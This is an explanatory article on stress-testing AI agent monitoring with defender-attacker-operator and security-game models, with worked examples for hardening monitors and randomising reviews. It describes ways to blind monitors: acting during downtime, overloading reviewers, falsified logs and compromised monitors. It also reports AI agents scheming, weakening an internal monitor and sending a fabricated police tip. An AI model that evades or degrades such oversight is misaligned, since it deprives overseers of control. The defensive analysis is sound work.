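# Testing AI monitoring and oversight systems against deliberate disruption

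## What is an AI monitoring system, and who might try to disrupt it?

An AI monitoring system includes everything between an AI system's action and a human decision about that action: records, the channels that carry them, programs that scan them, alerts, the people who read the alerts, and the means to stop a run. Developers need such systems because they give more and more work to *agents*, AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps with tools such as a command line, a browser or a company database, and nobody can watch every step. A monitoring system can fail by accident or because someone disrupts it on purpose. *Deliberate disruption* is an attack intended to make the system miss, delay or misreport activity. To learn how well they would withstand such an attack, defenders have to devise it themselves before anyone else does and try it under safe conditions. Much of the theory for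 doing so comes from work on pipelines, power grids and border patrols, and is much older than AI agents.

### One action, from record to decision

A company might ask a coding agent to repair a payment program, and partway through, the agent might run a command that opens a connection to a computer outside the company. The harness, which is the software that passes the model's commands to real tools and returns the results, writes a *record* of the time, the agent's identity, the command, its result, and often the reasoning text the model produced before acting. *Transport* carries the record from the agent's machine to a store elsewhere, ideally one the agent cannot access. An *automated monitor* reads the record there. The monitor may be a few fixed rules, such as a list of permitted addresses, or a second language model that reads the whole history of the run and scores how suspicious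 it looks. A score above some threshold raises an *alert*, which joins a queue for a *human reviewer*. The reviewer looks at what the agent did before and after the connection and judges whether the connection was a sensible part of the repair. The last step is the *decision to stop*, in which the reviewer ends the run, withdraws the agent's passwords and access keys, or lets the agent continue.

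Real systems don't always follow this order. Some monitors block an action before it takes effect, and others end the run immediately and leave the human to decide whether it may restart. Stopping an agent can also be difficult. ExecutiveGov reports that participants at a May 2026 workshop on AI incidents, held by the US standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), noted that an agent may have access to many tools and connected services, so it may still be able to act elsewhere after a single machine is cut off.

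### How good is the service?

The *monitored share* is the fraction of AI activity that reaches the monitoring system, and it depends on where one counts. In October 2026, three US agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), issued voluntary guidance titled *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). According to the National Law Review's summary, they want developers to monitor the model, the harness, the host machine and the network. A co-founder of the security vendor Mitiga objected, in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, that this leaves out identity, meaning the accounts, tokens and permissions through which a deployed agent acts. Participants at the NIST workshop had the opposite worry, that tools that watch only networks, devices and accounts may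 miss changes in a model's behaviour and unauthorised actions by an agent. Both complaints can be right. A company may record every network connection but none of the reasoning that led to it, so a claim of "95 per cent monitored" means little unless the company specifies which activity it counted.

The *detection rate* is the share of harmful actions reaching the system that raise an alert. *False alarms* are alerts about harmless actions. *Review capacity* is the number of alerts reviewers can examine properly in a given time, and *delay* is the time from the action to the stop.

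The first four of these interact, so a monitor that catches more harmful actions can leave human reviewers seeing fewer of them. In a made-up example, a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which 900,000 reach the monitor. The monitor catches 80 per cent of harmful actions and raises an alert on 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. That makes about 900 false alarms a day, and the reviewers can check only 300 alerts. If they pick alerts at random, the chance that a person sees a given harmful action is 0.9 × 0.8 × 1/3, or 24 per cent. If the company lowers the alert threshold, so that detection rises to 95 per cent and false alarms triple to 2,700, that chance falls to 0.9 × 0.95 × 1/9, which is under 10 per cent. Reviewing the highest-scoring alerts first will reduce this effect, provided that harmful actions tend to score higher than harmless ones.

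Delay should be measured against how long the harm takes to become irreversible. An alert that a reviewer reads after two hours may be in time to halt a slow theft of data, but it comes too late to stop a deletion that takes a second. Workshop participants warned that agent failures and automated attacks may unfold faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Some delays are much longer. The TechRadar piece cites a statement by the AI developer Anthropic that a fabricated tip, which one of its models sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, went undetected for 72 days.

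Nobody has settled how to monitor AI systems well once they are in use, let alone how to measure how well the monitoring works. NIST (2026), based on three workshops and a literature review, lists gaps, barriers and open questions, along with repeated calls for more guidance on methods.

### Kinds of disruption

An attacker who disrupts a monitoring system worsens one or more of these measures. This can happen in four general ways, each of which can also occur without anyone intending it.

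| Kind of disruption | What goes wrong | Measure that suffers first | An accident with the same effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost coverage | Activity leaves no record, or the record never arrives | Monitored share | A logging program crashes |
| Overload | Alerts outrun the reviewers | Review capacity | A software update sets off thousands of harmless alerts |
| Corrupted records | The record no longer matches what the agent did | Detection rate | A clock error puts events in the wrong order |
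| Delayed response | The decision comes after the harm | Delay | The only reviewer on duty falls ill |

A reviewer often cannot tell an accident from an attack by the first symptoms, which is a reason to respond to both in the same way. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the US agencies ask for shutdown policies that cover monitor outages as well as tampering. But shutdowns can go too far. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) starts its framework for AI incidents from the premise that incidents are inevitable, and warns that responders who cannot establish how far an incident reaches may suspend far more than they need to. An attacker might be content with that result, since making the records untrustworthy could be enough to halt useful work even if no harmful action gets through.

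### Who might do it

*Outsiders* start with no legitimate access. They may break into the company's network, or place text where the agent will read it and treat it as an instruction, which security researchers call prompt injection. In July 2025, with OpenAI's consent, a US government team attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the team first thought the flaws it had found were useless to an attacker. That was a reasonable view of each flaw alone, but after further analysis the team combined them with a hijacking of the agent and got through about half the time.

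*Insiders* are employees and contractors. They already have passwords, they know which alerts their colleagues tend to dismiss without checking, and some of them maintain the monitors. CISA's updated guide to insider threats covers remote work, which has blurred the boundary between physical and digital access, according to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar*.

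*States* have money, staff and patience. A state can recruit an insider and run an intrusion from outside in the same operation, and it can wait a year between the two. These advantages may set states apart less than they once did, because attackers of all kinds now use AI to automate each stage of an intrusion. The NSA describes this trend in guidance covered by ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats* (2026).

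*AI agents* are unusual because they already have access to a company's systems. Companies give them tools, and many have them work on the code that runs the business, including the monitors. Researchers use the word *scheming* for an AI system that pretends to share its developer's aims while secretly pursuing others. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how the company and the evaluation group Apollo Research tested for covert actions, a proxy for scheming that they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. In controlled tests, the model o3 took covert actions 13 per cent of the time and o4-mini 8.7 per cent. Training the models to reason about a set of anti-scheming rules reduced the rates to 0.4 and 0.3 per cent, though the researchers cautioned that a model may behave better when it recognises a test. The settings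 were also artificial, and newer models have since replaced both. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, OpenAI disclosed on 20 October 2026 that two of its agents had weakened parts of an internal monitoring system during ordinary coding work, and that it did not yet have a satisfying explanation.

An agent that weakens a monitor could be classed as an adversary or as a faulty tool, and older classifications do not help much in deciding which. At the NIST workshop, In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm serving the US intelligence agencies, presented a 2021 white paper that divides AI failures into unintentional and intentional ones. The paper lists unauthorised decisions as unintentional, alongside user error, which may well be right for most of them. But a defender can plan without settling what the agent intends, because the methods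 for dealing with adversaries apply wherever behaviour adapts to the defences and tends towards their gaps. An agent under strong pressure to finish a task could behave that way without any hostile aim.

### What US agencies call a control incident

In their guidance of 16 October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA define an "SI control incident" as an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures. The definition covers those that the operator, meaning the organisation that runs the agent, has set up to define the scope of the task or to ensure human oversight.

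SI stands for "super intelligence". An executive order of 29 September 2026 instructed US federal agencies to use this term instead of "artificial intelligence" in everything except statutes and documents already issued. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the new term covers the same systems as the existing statutory definition of AI. "SI agents" in an American government document therefore means the same as "AI agents", however capable the agents are.

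The agencies call an action "uninstructed" when neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take it. This excludes cases where an agent follows instructions that an outsider planted in a web page, or where someone deliberately trained a hidden trigger, a *backdoor*, into the model. The National Law Review distinguishes a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent that nobody instructed breaks into a third party's computers. Some control incidents have little to do with computer security; the agencies' examples include unauthorised payments and unauthorised movements of physical machinery. The agencies also define a *near-miss* as an event that stopped short of an incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or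 imminent risk of one.

The TechRadar author, thinking of companies damaged by other people's agents, calls the exclusion a blind spot. But it can be defended because it separates two kinds of inquiry. An investigator who asks why an agent departed from its task will examine its training and instructions, while one who asks who hijacked it will look for an intruder. For someone testing a monitoring system, however, the distinction is unhelpful, because an agent acting unprompted and an agent under an outsider's control may issue the same command, leave the same gap in the records and cause the same loss. A test programme that used the definition to set its scope would omit outsiders who work through an agent and insiders who plant a backdoor.

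### Why chance is a poor guide

Engineers have established methods for judging whether a system will keep running. Operators of a power grid may call it robust if no single breakdown can bring it down. In *fault-tree analysis*, used in power plants and transport systems, engineers identify the smallest combinations of events that would cause a failure, estimate their probabilities, and accept the design if the total probability is low enough. In *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006) argue that a system can meet both standards and still fail under an intelligent attack. They wrote about terrorist threats to oil reserves, borders and power lines, but their argument applies to AI monitoring with little change.

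Suppose two separate channels carry an agent's records, and each is out of service 0.1 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, both are down together for one millionth of the time, or about half a minute a year. That is a good result for accidental failures, but an attacker who can disable two components at once can keep both channels down for as long as the attack lasts. The one-in-a-million figure does not apply to such an attack because it assumes that the channels fail by chance.

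A monitor that runs 99.9 per cent of the time is down for nearly nine hours a year. A random error by an agent has a one in a thousand chance of falling within those hours, but an adversary who can tell when the monitor is down will act then. Average detection rates can mislead in the same way. If a monitor always catches 99 types of harmful action and never catches the hundredth, it detects 99 per cent of an even mixture, but nothing from an adversary who has found the hundredth type and uses only that.

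All three examples depend on the adversary knowing something about the system. Brown and colleagues considered this a safe assumption. They cite a captured al Qaeda manual which claims that open sources yield at least 80 per cent of the information about an enemy, and report that in their own exercises public sources often supplied everything needed to plan a devastating attack. They therefore advise defenders to assume that the attacker has all the necessary information and will use limited means to do the greatest possible damage. If the attacker knows less or makes mistakes, the defender does no worse than expected.

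Brown and colleagues argue that civilian planners should prepare for attacks that are possible rather than those they think likely, because they have little of the military's experience in estimating which course an enemy will take. Planners who deal with AI agents have even less experience. Worst-case protection is still expensive, and the money may go towards attacks that never come instead of more likely problems. Reliability analysis remains the right tool for crashes and clock errors, which are common, but good performance when no one is attacking is weak evidence about performance under attack. *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) describes two organisations that asked CISA to send simulated intruders. At one, the intruders took over several workstations and moved on to further systems without the security staff raising an alert. At the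 other, the staff caught and isolated the first attempt. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but an organisation that has never run such an exercise has no good way of knowing which of the two it resembles.

### The vocabulary of games

Situations in which an opponent also makes choices are usually studied with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other parties, called *players*, decide. A *strategy* is a player's complete plan, and a *payoff* is a number that expresses how good an outcome is for a player. A *best response* is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against the other player's strategy.

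A small example shows how the terms fit together. A company runs two streams of agent activity, one on live customer systems and one on test systems, and its reviewer can examine only one of them each day. An unexamined attack causes a loss of 6 on the live stream and 3 on the test stream. The reviewer always catches an attack on the stream they examine, and a caught attack causes no loss.

| Company's loss | Attack on live stream | Attack on test stream |
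|---|---|---|
| Reviewer examines live stream | 0 | 3 |
| Reviewer examines test stream | 6 | 0 |

If the attacker's gain always equals the company's loss, the payoffs in every cell add up to zero and the game is *zero-sum*. Brown and colleagues make a similar assumption in an example about guarding subway stations, where the attacker values each station as much as the city does. The zero-sum assumption will often be false, because an agent that gets around a check to finish a task sooner gains something unrelated to what its employer loses.

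If the reviewer always examines the live stream, the attacker's best response is to attack the test stream, and the company loses 3. Always examining the test stream is worse, with a loss of 6. The company can do better with a *mixed strategy*, which means choosing at random with fixed odds. Let *p* be the probability that the reviewer examines the live stream. The company's expected loss is 6(1 − *p*) from an attack on the live stream and 3*p* from an attack on the test stream. Both equal 2 when *p* = 2/3, so the company reduces its expected loss from 3 to 2 without adding reviewers. This limit holds whatever the attacker wants, so it applies even if the game is not zero-sum.

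In a *Stackelberg game*, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes it and responds. The game is named after the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 described a market in which one firm fixes its output before its rivals do. A company is a leader in this sense if it publishes its review policy, or keeps to it long enough for others to infer it. An observer gains from knowing that the company always reviews the live stream. But if the company picks the live stream at random with odds of two in three, the expected loss is still 2 even when the observer knows the odds, as long as each day's draw stays secret.

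In some of these games, the attacker leads instead of the defender. In the basic model of Brown and colleagues, the attacker leads by striking, and the operator follows by running whatever is left as well as possible. A defender who protects some of the parts beforehand adds a move before both.

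## How does a model find the worst that an attacker could do?

Operations researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School, including Brown and colleagues, build such a model from the inside out, starting with the operator, then adding the attacker and finally the defender. In 2006 they called the full version a defender-attacker-defender model, since the organisation that protects a system usually also runs it. Brown and Craparo (2023) named the operator separately in *Implementing Defender-Attacker-Operator (DAO) Optimization, with a Military Force Deployment Example*. Their term, *defender-attacker-operator model*, is clearer because choosing what to protect and running whatever survives the attack are different jobs.

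### The operator's problem

An operator tries to run a system as cheaply as its limits allow:

min over *y* in *Y* of *cy*

In this formula, *y* is a list of operating decisions, such as how much oil to pump down each pipeline. *Y* is the set of decisions that the system's capacities and obligations permit, and *c* lists the cost of each decision. The total cost, *cy*, is the sum of each decision multiplied by its cost. Costs include penalties for whatever the system fails to deliver, and in a monitoring system these penalties usually matter far more than the running costs.

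Suppose a company runs three streams of agent activity, with 60,000, 30,000 and 20,000 actions an hour. Monitors A and B can each read all of stream 1. Only monitor C can read stream 2, and only monitor D can read stream 3. The operator decides which monitor reads what, and the loss is the number of unread actions, in thousands an hour. So *c* holds a 1 for every thousand unread actions and a 0 for every thousand read actions. The limits in *Y* are that the read and unread actions on each stream add up to its total, and that no monitor exceeds its capacity. While all four monitors work, the operator can reduce the loss to 0 by assigning stream 1 to A, to B, or to both in any split.

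The number of unread actions is only one possible measure of loss. *Analyzing the Vulnerability of Critical Infrastructure to Attack and Planning Defenses* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2005) describes a model that places sensors in the Washington subway to minimise the worst-case time before anyone detects a contaminant. A company worried about slow reviews could likewise measure its loss in hours. It could also weight the streams by the harm each can do. If every unread action on stream 3 counted three times, the loss would be 60 without monitor D and only 30 without C, and this would change the whole analysis below. The defender has to choose the measure first, and later calculations won't reveal a poor choice.

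Counting unread actions also makes the monitors look more effective than they are, because it ignores their detection rate and delay. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary monograph by two Federal Reserve researchers, proves that, under its assumptions, monitoring at run time doesn't change the risk of a sudden irreversible action such as sending a payment, because the harm is complete before anyone can intervene. Only removing beforehand the agent's ability to take such an action lowers that risk. The loss in the example is therefore best read as a measure of lost oversight, which is related to harm but not identical to it.

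### Adding the attacker

The attacker chooses a plan *x*, a list with a 1 for every component that the attacker disables and a 0 for every other. *X* is the set of plans within the attack budget. Since an attack takes options away from the operator, the set of possible operating decisions now depends on the plan, and the formula becomes

max over *x* in *X* of (min over *y* in *Y*(*x*) of *cy*)

The part in brackets is the best result the operator can achieve with what is left after plan *x*. The attacker picks the plan that makes this best result as bad as possible, and the loss under that plan is the worst-case loss. Brown and colleagues call this an attacker-defender model, and much of the literature calls it an interdiction model. When the operator is named separately, it is an *attacker-operator model*.

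For the four monitors the inner problem has a simple answer. Let A stand for 1 if the attacker disables monitor A and 0 if not, and likewise for B, C and D. After the operator has responded,

loss = 60 × A × B + 30 × C + 20 × D

The first term is a product because the operator loses stream 1 only if both of its monitors go down. Adding up the damage from single attacks therefore can't identify the worst plan.

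| Attack budget | Most damaging plan | Worst-case loss (thousand unread actions an hour) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | 30 |
| 2 | A and B | 60 |
| 3 | A, B and C | 90 |
| 4 | All four | 110 |

The company loses nothing if only A or only B is disabled, so an engineer who tested the monitors one at a time would conclude that stream 1 was the safest of the three. An attacker with a budget of 2 would target that stream by disabling both A and B. Two random failures do much less damage on average. Of the six pairs of monitors that could fail together, A and B cause a loss of 60, C and D cause a loss of 50, two pairs cause a loss of 30 and two cause a loss of 20. The average loss is 35, a little over half of what the attacker causes.

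The figures depend on the operator's response as well as on the attack. If stream 1 normally runs through A and nobody switches it to B when A goes down, a single attack causes a loss of 60. *Operational Models of Infrastructure Resilience* (Alderson, Brown and Carlyle, 2015) concedes that real operators are not optimal, but argues that a model with roughly the right objectives and constraints still behaves far more like the real system than one that leaves operation out. That seems fair for a power grid, whose controllers solve optimisation problems all day. It is less certain for a monitoring system in which a person must notice the outage before anyone switches the stream. A cautious defender could run the calculation with and without the switch.

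Brown and colleagues also allow for attacks that remove only part of a component's capacity, which would fit an overloaded team of reviewers, and for attacks that raise the cost of using it, which would fit delay. They adjust the attack budget for components that fail together. In their power-grid example, when two lines hang on the same towers, an attack on one counts as an attack on both. Monitors can also share a point of failure. Nagaraj and Lee give the example of several monitors that parse the same audit log, so one falsified log misleads them all. If A and B depended on a single log in this way, the worst-case loss for a budget of 1 would be 60 instead of 30, and the second monitor would give no extra protection against that attack.

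### Adding the defender

The defender moves first and chooses *w*, a list of the components to harden, from the set *W* of protection plans that the money allows:

min over *w* in *W* of (max over *x* in *X*(*w*) of (min over *y* in *Y*(*x*) of *cy*))

The attacker sees *w* and picks the most damaging plan still available. The operator then responds as before. In the example, hardening a monitor fixes its value in the loss formula at 0. The table gives the worst-case loss for several choices of *w*.

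| Hardened monitors | Budget 1 | Budget 2 | Budget 3 | Budget 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 60 | 90 | 110 |
| C | 20 | 60 | 80 | 80 |
| A (or B) | 30 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| C and D | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| A and B | 30 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| C and A (or C and B) | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

If a company can harden one monitor and the attacker has a budget of 1, the company should harden C, which reduces the loss from 30 to 20. Against a budget of 2, hardening C achieves nothing because the attacker would target A and B anyway. The company should instead harden A or B, and the attacker would then target C and D for a loss of 50. If the company can harden two monitors against a budget of 2, it should harden C and either A or B, which leaves a loss of 20.

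So the right priority depends on how much the attacker can do at once, which the defender seldom knows. The 2005 tutorial recommends solving the model for a range of attack budgets. *Vulnerability-Based Optimal Grid Defense Strategies for Enhancing Cyber-Physical Energy System Resilience* (2025) notes that the three-stage model must be rerun whenever the attack budget, the protection budget or the load on the grid changes.

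Alderson and colleagues plot the results as a *resilience curve*, which shows the worst-case loss for each number of components lost. Each row of the table above is such a curve. Their example is a small fuel network with two depots and fourteen customers, built so that no single broken link cuts anyone off. It costs 25 dollars to run undisturbed and 33 dollars after the worst single break. After the worst two breaks it costs 62 dollars, since five customers now get nothing, and after the worst five it costs 131 dollars. They then compare three ways of spending a fixed sum on the network. One of these, a new link, is a close second against two attacks and the best against any other number, so they would build it. The same reasoning favours hardening A over C in the monitor example. Hardening A is worse by 10 against a budget of 1, better by 10 against a budget of 2, and better by 30 against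 anything larger. A company that was confident it faced only single attacks could still reasonably choose C.

### The flaw in ranked lists

Military planners usually set priorities by listing the assets to defend. US Army doctrine has them consider how essential each asset is, how open it is to attack, how hard it would be to restore, and how likely an enemy is to strike it. Brown and colleagues reject such lists for infrastructure. A defender who follows a list and finds money for one more asset keeps everything already chosen and adds the next entry, but the best two assets to defend may not include the best single one. In their example, a town with one bomb-disposal truck puts it in the centre, but with two trucks it would choose two other sites.

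The attacker's choices in the monitor example have the same property. The best single target is C, but the best pair is A and B. Suppose a company ranks the monitors by the loss from disabling each one alone. C comes first with 30, D second with 20, and A and B last with 0. If the company hardens the top two, C and D, an attacker with a budget of 2 can still disable A and B and inflict a loss of 60, the same as if the company had hardened nothing.

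A better score would not solve the problem, because a component's worth depends on which others still work. Alderson and colleagues warn against using stand-ins such as replacement cost or the number of connections, and note that even in simple networks the most important link need not be the one that carries the most. They would like something similar to the *Shapley value*, a game theory measure of each player's contribution to a group, averaged over all the orders in which the group could form. The Shapley values for the monitors are 30 each for A, B and C and 20 for D. These values fairly describe what each monitor contributes, but the three-way tie is little help to someone who has to choose among them.

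Protecting everything in the most damaging attack is not always the best defense. Against a budget of 2, that means hardening A and B, which leaves a loss of 50, whereas hardening A and C would leave a loss of 20. A and B both monitor stream 1, so B is not worth hardening once A is safe.

Priority lists are useful in practice because organisations pay for protection in stages and need to know what to do first. Alderson and colleagues accept this, and suggest solving for the best single component to protect, fixing that choice, then solving for the next. In their fuel network, the best defences against three attacks happen to form a priority list. The procedure also works well in the monitor example for a budget of 2, giving A first and C second. They object to scoring components separately and trusting the resulting order. A list derived from a model of the whole system is much easier to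 justify.

### Oil, borders and electricity

By 2006 the school had about 70 unclassified case studies of this kind, all done in much the same way. The faculty defined a hypothetical but realistic scenario, a red team of military officers studying at the school gathered data from public sources only, and together they built and solved a model. Nobody carried out an attack, so the results show what a model implies about a system but can't show how a real attack would have gone. Three of the cases correspond to different versions of the model.

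The attacker-operator version suited the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve, which then held 700 million barrels of crude oil in underground caverns. The team modelled its Louisiana section as a network in which oil flows from two storage sites to four refineries, four ports and 14 export pipelines. They counted any fall below maximum output in a national emergency as a loss. Without protection, an attacker can stop the flow altogether by destroying just the two storage sites. The team tried two defences by hand. If a "critical backbone" that keeps both sites connected to many parts of the network is protected, the attacker must destroy at least seven other components before output falls below half. A ten-mile security zone around each site preserves three-quarters of capacity no matter how many attacks follow. A full three-stage model would have been easy to solve for such a small network, but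 the team preferred to explore a few options first. A company mapping its own monitors for the first time could sensibly do the same.

In the model for Yuma, Arizona, a defender tries to catch a single infiltrator crossing from Mexico. The model has no operator, because nothing needs rerouting after the attack. The defender spends a budget on sensors, checkpoints and patrols, and the infiltrator then takes the route with the best chance of getting through. If detections on different stretches of a route are independent, the chance of passing the whole route unnoticed is the product of the chances for each stretch. Three stretches at 0.9 each give about 0.73. The defender tries to make the highest such chance across all routes as low as possible.

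With no improvements, the modelled chance of detection was 0.04. One package of visible measures, with a checkpoint, an observation post, two road patrols, a helicopter and sensors on up to 15 road segments, raised it to 0.07, and a second checkpoint raised it to 0.11. With two surprise roadblocks and a hidden sensor field on the infiltrator's preferred route through downtown Yuma, it rose to 0.6. Brown and colleagues consider the comparison plausible but the absolute figures questionable. The advantage wouldn't last, because the same game is played many times and infiltrators would learn about the hidden measures. They suggest that a lasting advantage needs a game in which both sides keep their choices secret, which leads towards randomised checks.

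Of the three cases, they solved the full defender-attacker-operator model only for the electric grid. They used a standard test grid with 48 junctions, 69 power lines and 66 generating units. The attacker could cut four lines, the defender could protect eight, and each megawatt-hour of unmet demand cost 1,000 dollars.

| Defence | Loss after the best attack (dollars an hour) |
|---|---|
| None | 915,023 |
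| Protect all four lines in the worst attack, then the best four others | 538,192 |
| Best eight lines | 421,028 |

The best defence protects only two of the four lines that the attacker would cut in an undefended grid. Once those two are protected, the other two are no longer worth the attacker's effort. Protecting all four first, as a planner might naturally do, costs almost 28 per cent more. Brown and colleagues think the gap would be larger in practice, because a planner who follows this rule will probably not choose the remaining four lines perfectly.

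### What the red teams learned

The most damaging attacks, and the best defences against them, were often ones that nobody expected. A given set of attackers could sometimes do more harm than the researchers had predicted, and sometimes less. The targets were sometimes not the obvious components that a search for single points of failure turns up. Using a later model from the school, of the San Francisco Bay Area's roads, Alderson and colleagues report that blocking a small section of one motorway for a day disrupted commuters more than closing any one of the seven major bridges for the same time. The result is easier to believe because the model had already matched rush-hour traffic under many real conditions, including the loss of the Bay Bridge during repairs.

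Brown and colleagues found rules of thumb useful for choosing a reasonable defence, provided that someone has first measured the vulnerability properly. Using the same rules to find the weak points is dangerous, because a real attacker may find a more damaging attack than the rules identify. They also advise defenders to protect groups of critical components instead of backing up the least reliable ones. For a monitoring team, the monitor that crashes most often would not necessarily be the one to harden.

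Efficiency turned out to make supply chains fragile, because a company that spends exactly the right amount on the right bottlenecks ends up with a chain in which breaking any link cuts something off. Road networks, which nobody designed so tightly, were very robust, while fuel pipelines were highly fragile. Hardening is often expensive, but a few alternative routes or some spare capacity in a better place may cost very little. A similar saving may be possible with the four monitors. If the company could set up monitor A to read stream 2 whenever C is down, while B took over stream 1, losing C alone would do no damage, and the company would not have to buy hardware or harden anything. An attacker with a budget of 2 could still silence A and B together, so this would supplement hardening, not replace it.

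### Later practice

By 2023 the method had been applied to a national transport network. Brown and Craparo model the movement of up to 40 US military units from their bases to ports and airports, over a network of 1,229 places and 2,077 connections by road, rail, air and sea. The defender can protect six components and the attacker can strike 14. A strike causes delay but doesn't block the route completely, so units may take a longer way round. In the largest case, the best defence protects the road exits from six bases. The attacker responds by striking ten other bases and four rail connections, because the railways have fewer alternative routes than the roads. Even with 20 protected components, the worst attack still degrades the operation by 5 per cent, and making the operation immune takes several hundred.

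They also compared a rule of thumb with the optimisation. The rule ranks components by how much an attack would delay them under the operator's normal plan, and protects the top six. The attacker then hits the next 14 on the list, and the operator reroutes as well as possible.

| Units moved | Added delay with the rule | Added delay with optimisation | No defence can do better than |
|---|---|---|---|
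| 1 | 4% | 8% | 4% |
| 8 | 3% | 4% | 3% |
| 20 | 12% | 6% | 5% |
| 30 | 22% | 7% | 6% |
| 40 | 19% | 13% | 9% |

The rule did better on the two smallest problems, because Brown and Craparo stop their calculation once it is within a set distance of the best possible answer. On the larger problems the rule did worse, by a factor of three for 30 units. The comparison probably favours the rule slightly, since the attacker also followed it, and a cleverer attacker might have found something worse. Brown and Craparo conclude that a simple rule may be good enough, but that a planner needs the last column, which comes from the optimisation, to know when to trust it.

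Some of their practical advice would carry over to monitoring. They express attacks and defences as changes in cost, so that the operator always has some possible response, even if it is a bad one. The "unread" option does this in the monitor example. They begin every calculation with no defences and no attacks, which makes mistakes in the model easier to spot. They normally accept an answer within 10 per cent of the best possible one, and even their largest case took only minutes on a laptop. They say they have much more to learn about explaining results that no simple rule can summarise, which matters because policymakers must be comfortable enough with the advice to act on it.

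### Has anyone modelled AI monitoring this way?

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a defender-attacker-operator model of an AI monitoring system, or reported results from trying the method on a real company's monitors. The four monitors are an illustration. Several related lines of research cover parts of the problem.

*Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (2026) proposes modelling AI oversight as a security game, a type of Stackelberg game in which a defender spreads limited resources over many targets and the attacker picks one. This model is suited to deciding which activity to inspect. It has no third stage in which an operator reroutes work after losing a monitor, and because each attack has a single target, it would not find a pair like A and B. *Katz Centrality-Based Security Allocation in Positive Networks* (2026) is closer in form, though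 it concerns control systems and not AI. Its defender places monitors to minimise the worst disruption an attack can cause while staying below the alarm threshold. The paper treats a fixed set of attacks and all admissible attacks as separate problems, much like the distinction between defending against a known plan and defending against any attack within a budget.

The closest work on AI itself is the monograph by Nagaraj and Lee. Their agents are watched by "sentinels", imperfect monitors that check only at intervals and some of which may be compromised. The adversary chooses the direction in which an agent's behaviour drifts, aiming for one that the sentinels together cannot detect. Nagaraj and Lee study whether the sentinels can notice the drift and act before the agent crosses a limit, whereas a defender-attacker-operator model is used to choose which monitors to harden. They describe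 their numbers as illustrative and calibrating the model to real systems as an open problem.

Their compromised sentinels also show where the infrastructure models fit AI monitoring least well. The last stage of the model depends on the operator finding out about the damage, as happens when a pipeline breaks. A monitor under attack may go on reporting that everything is normal. If monitor A did this, the operator would have no reason to move stream 1 to B, and one attack would cause a loss of 60 instead of none. Brown and Craparo mention work by Dahan and colleagues on attacks that only an inspection reveals, but their own model does not include such attacks. Running A and B side by side would reveal that they disagree, but not which one is right. Nagaraj and Lee cite the classical result that a group can reach a sound joint decision only if fewer than a third of its members are faulty, or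 fewer than half if they can authenticate their messages and all communicate directly. By that standard, stream 1 would need four monitors to withstand a single false one, or three with authentication and direct communication.

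## How should scarce checks be spread when an attacker is watching?

A hardened component is always protected, while a reviewer can examine only one thing at a time. But the reviewer can check somewhere different every hour, which makes an attack harder if the attacker cannot predict where. *Security games*, the type of Stackelberg game mentioned above, are the standard model for planning such unpredictable checks. The Los Angeles airport police and the US Federal Air Marshals have both used software based on these games to plan patrols.

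### Targets, payoffs and commitment

A *target* is anything the attacker might hit and the defender might check, such as an airport terminal, a flight or a stream of agent activity. The general model in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) assigns each side two payoffs per target, one if the target is being checked when it is attacked and one if it isn't. Checking the attacked target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. Checks on other targets don't affect the payoffs.

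The defender moves first by committing to a *check probability* for each target, and draws the actual checks at random. The attacker sees the probabilities but not the draw. If a target has check probability *c*, the attacker's expected gain from it is

*c* × (gain if checked) + (1 − *c*) × (gain if unchecked)

and the attacker's best response is to hit the target where this is highest. In a *strong Stackelberg equilibrium*, the defender has chosen the probabilities that work out best given this response, and an attacker with several equally good targets picks the one that suits the defender. That last condition sounds naive, but Korzhyk and colleagues point out that the defender can usually shift the probabilities very slightly, so that the attacker strictly prefers the target the defender had in mind.

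### One reviewer, three streams

The three streams in the monitor example carry 60, 30 and 20 thousand actions an hour. Suppose one reviewer can check one stream per period. If the attacker targets an unchecked stream, the company loses an amount equal to the stream's size, and the attacker gains the same amount. A check always catches an attack on the checked stream, and the company then loses nothing.

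| How the reviewer chooses | Check probabilities | Attacker's expected gain on streams 1, 2 and 3 | Company's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stream 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 30, 20 | 30 |
| Equal odds | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 40, 20, 13.3 | 40 |
| Odds in proportion to size | 0.55, 0.27, 0.18 | 27.3, 21.8, 16.4 | 27.3 |
| Best odds | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 20, 20, 20 | 20 |

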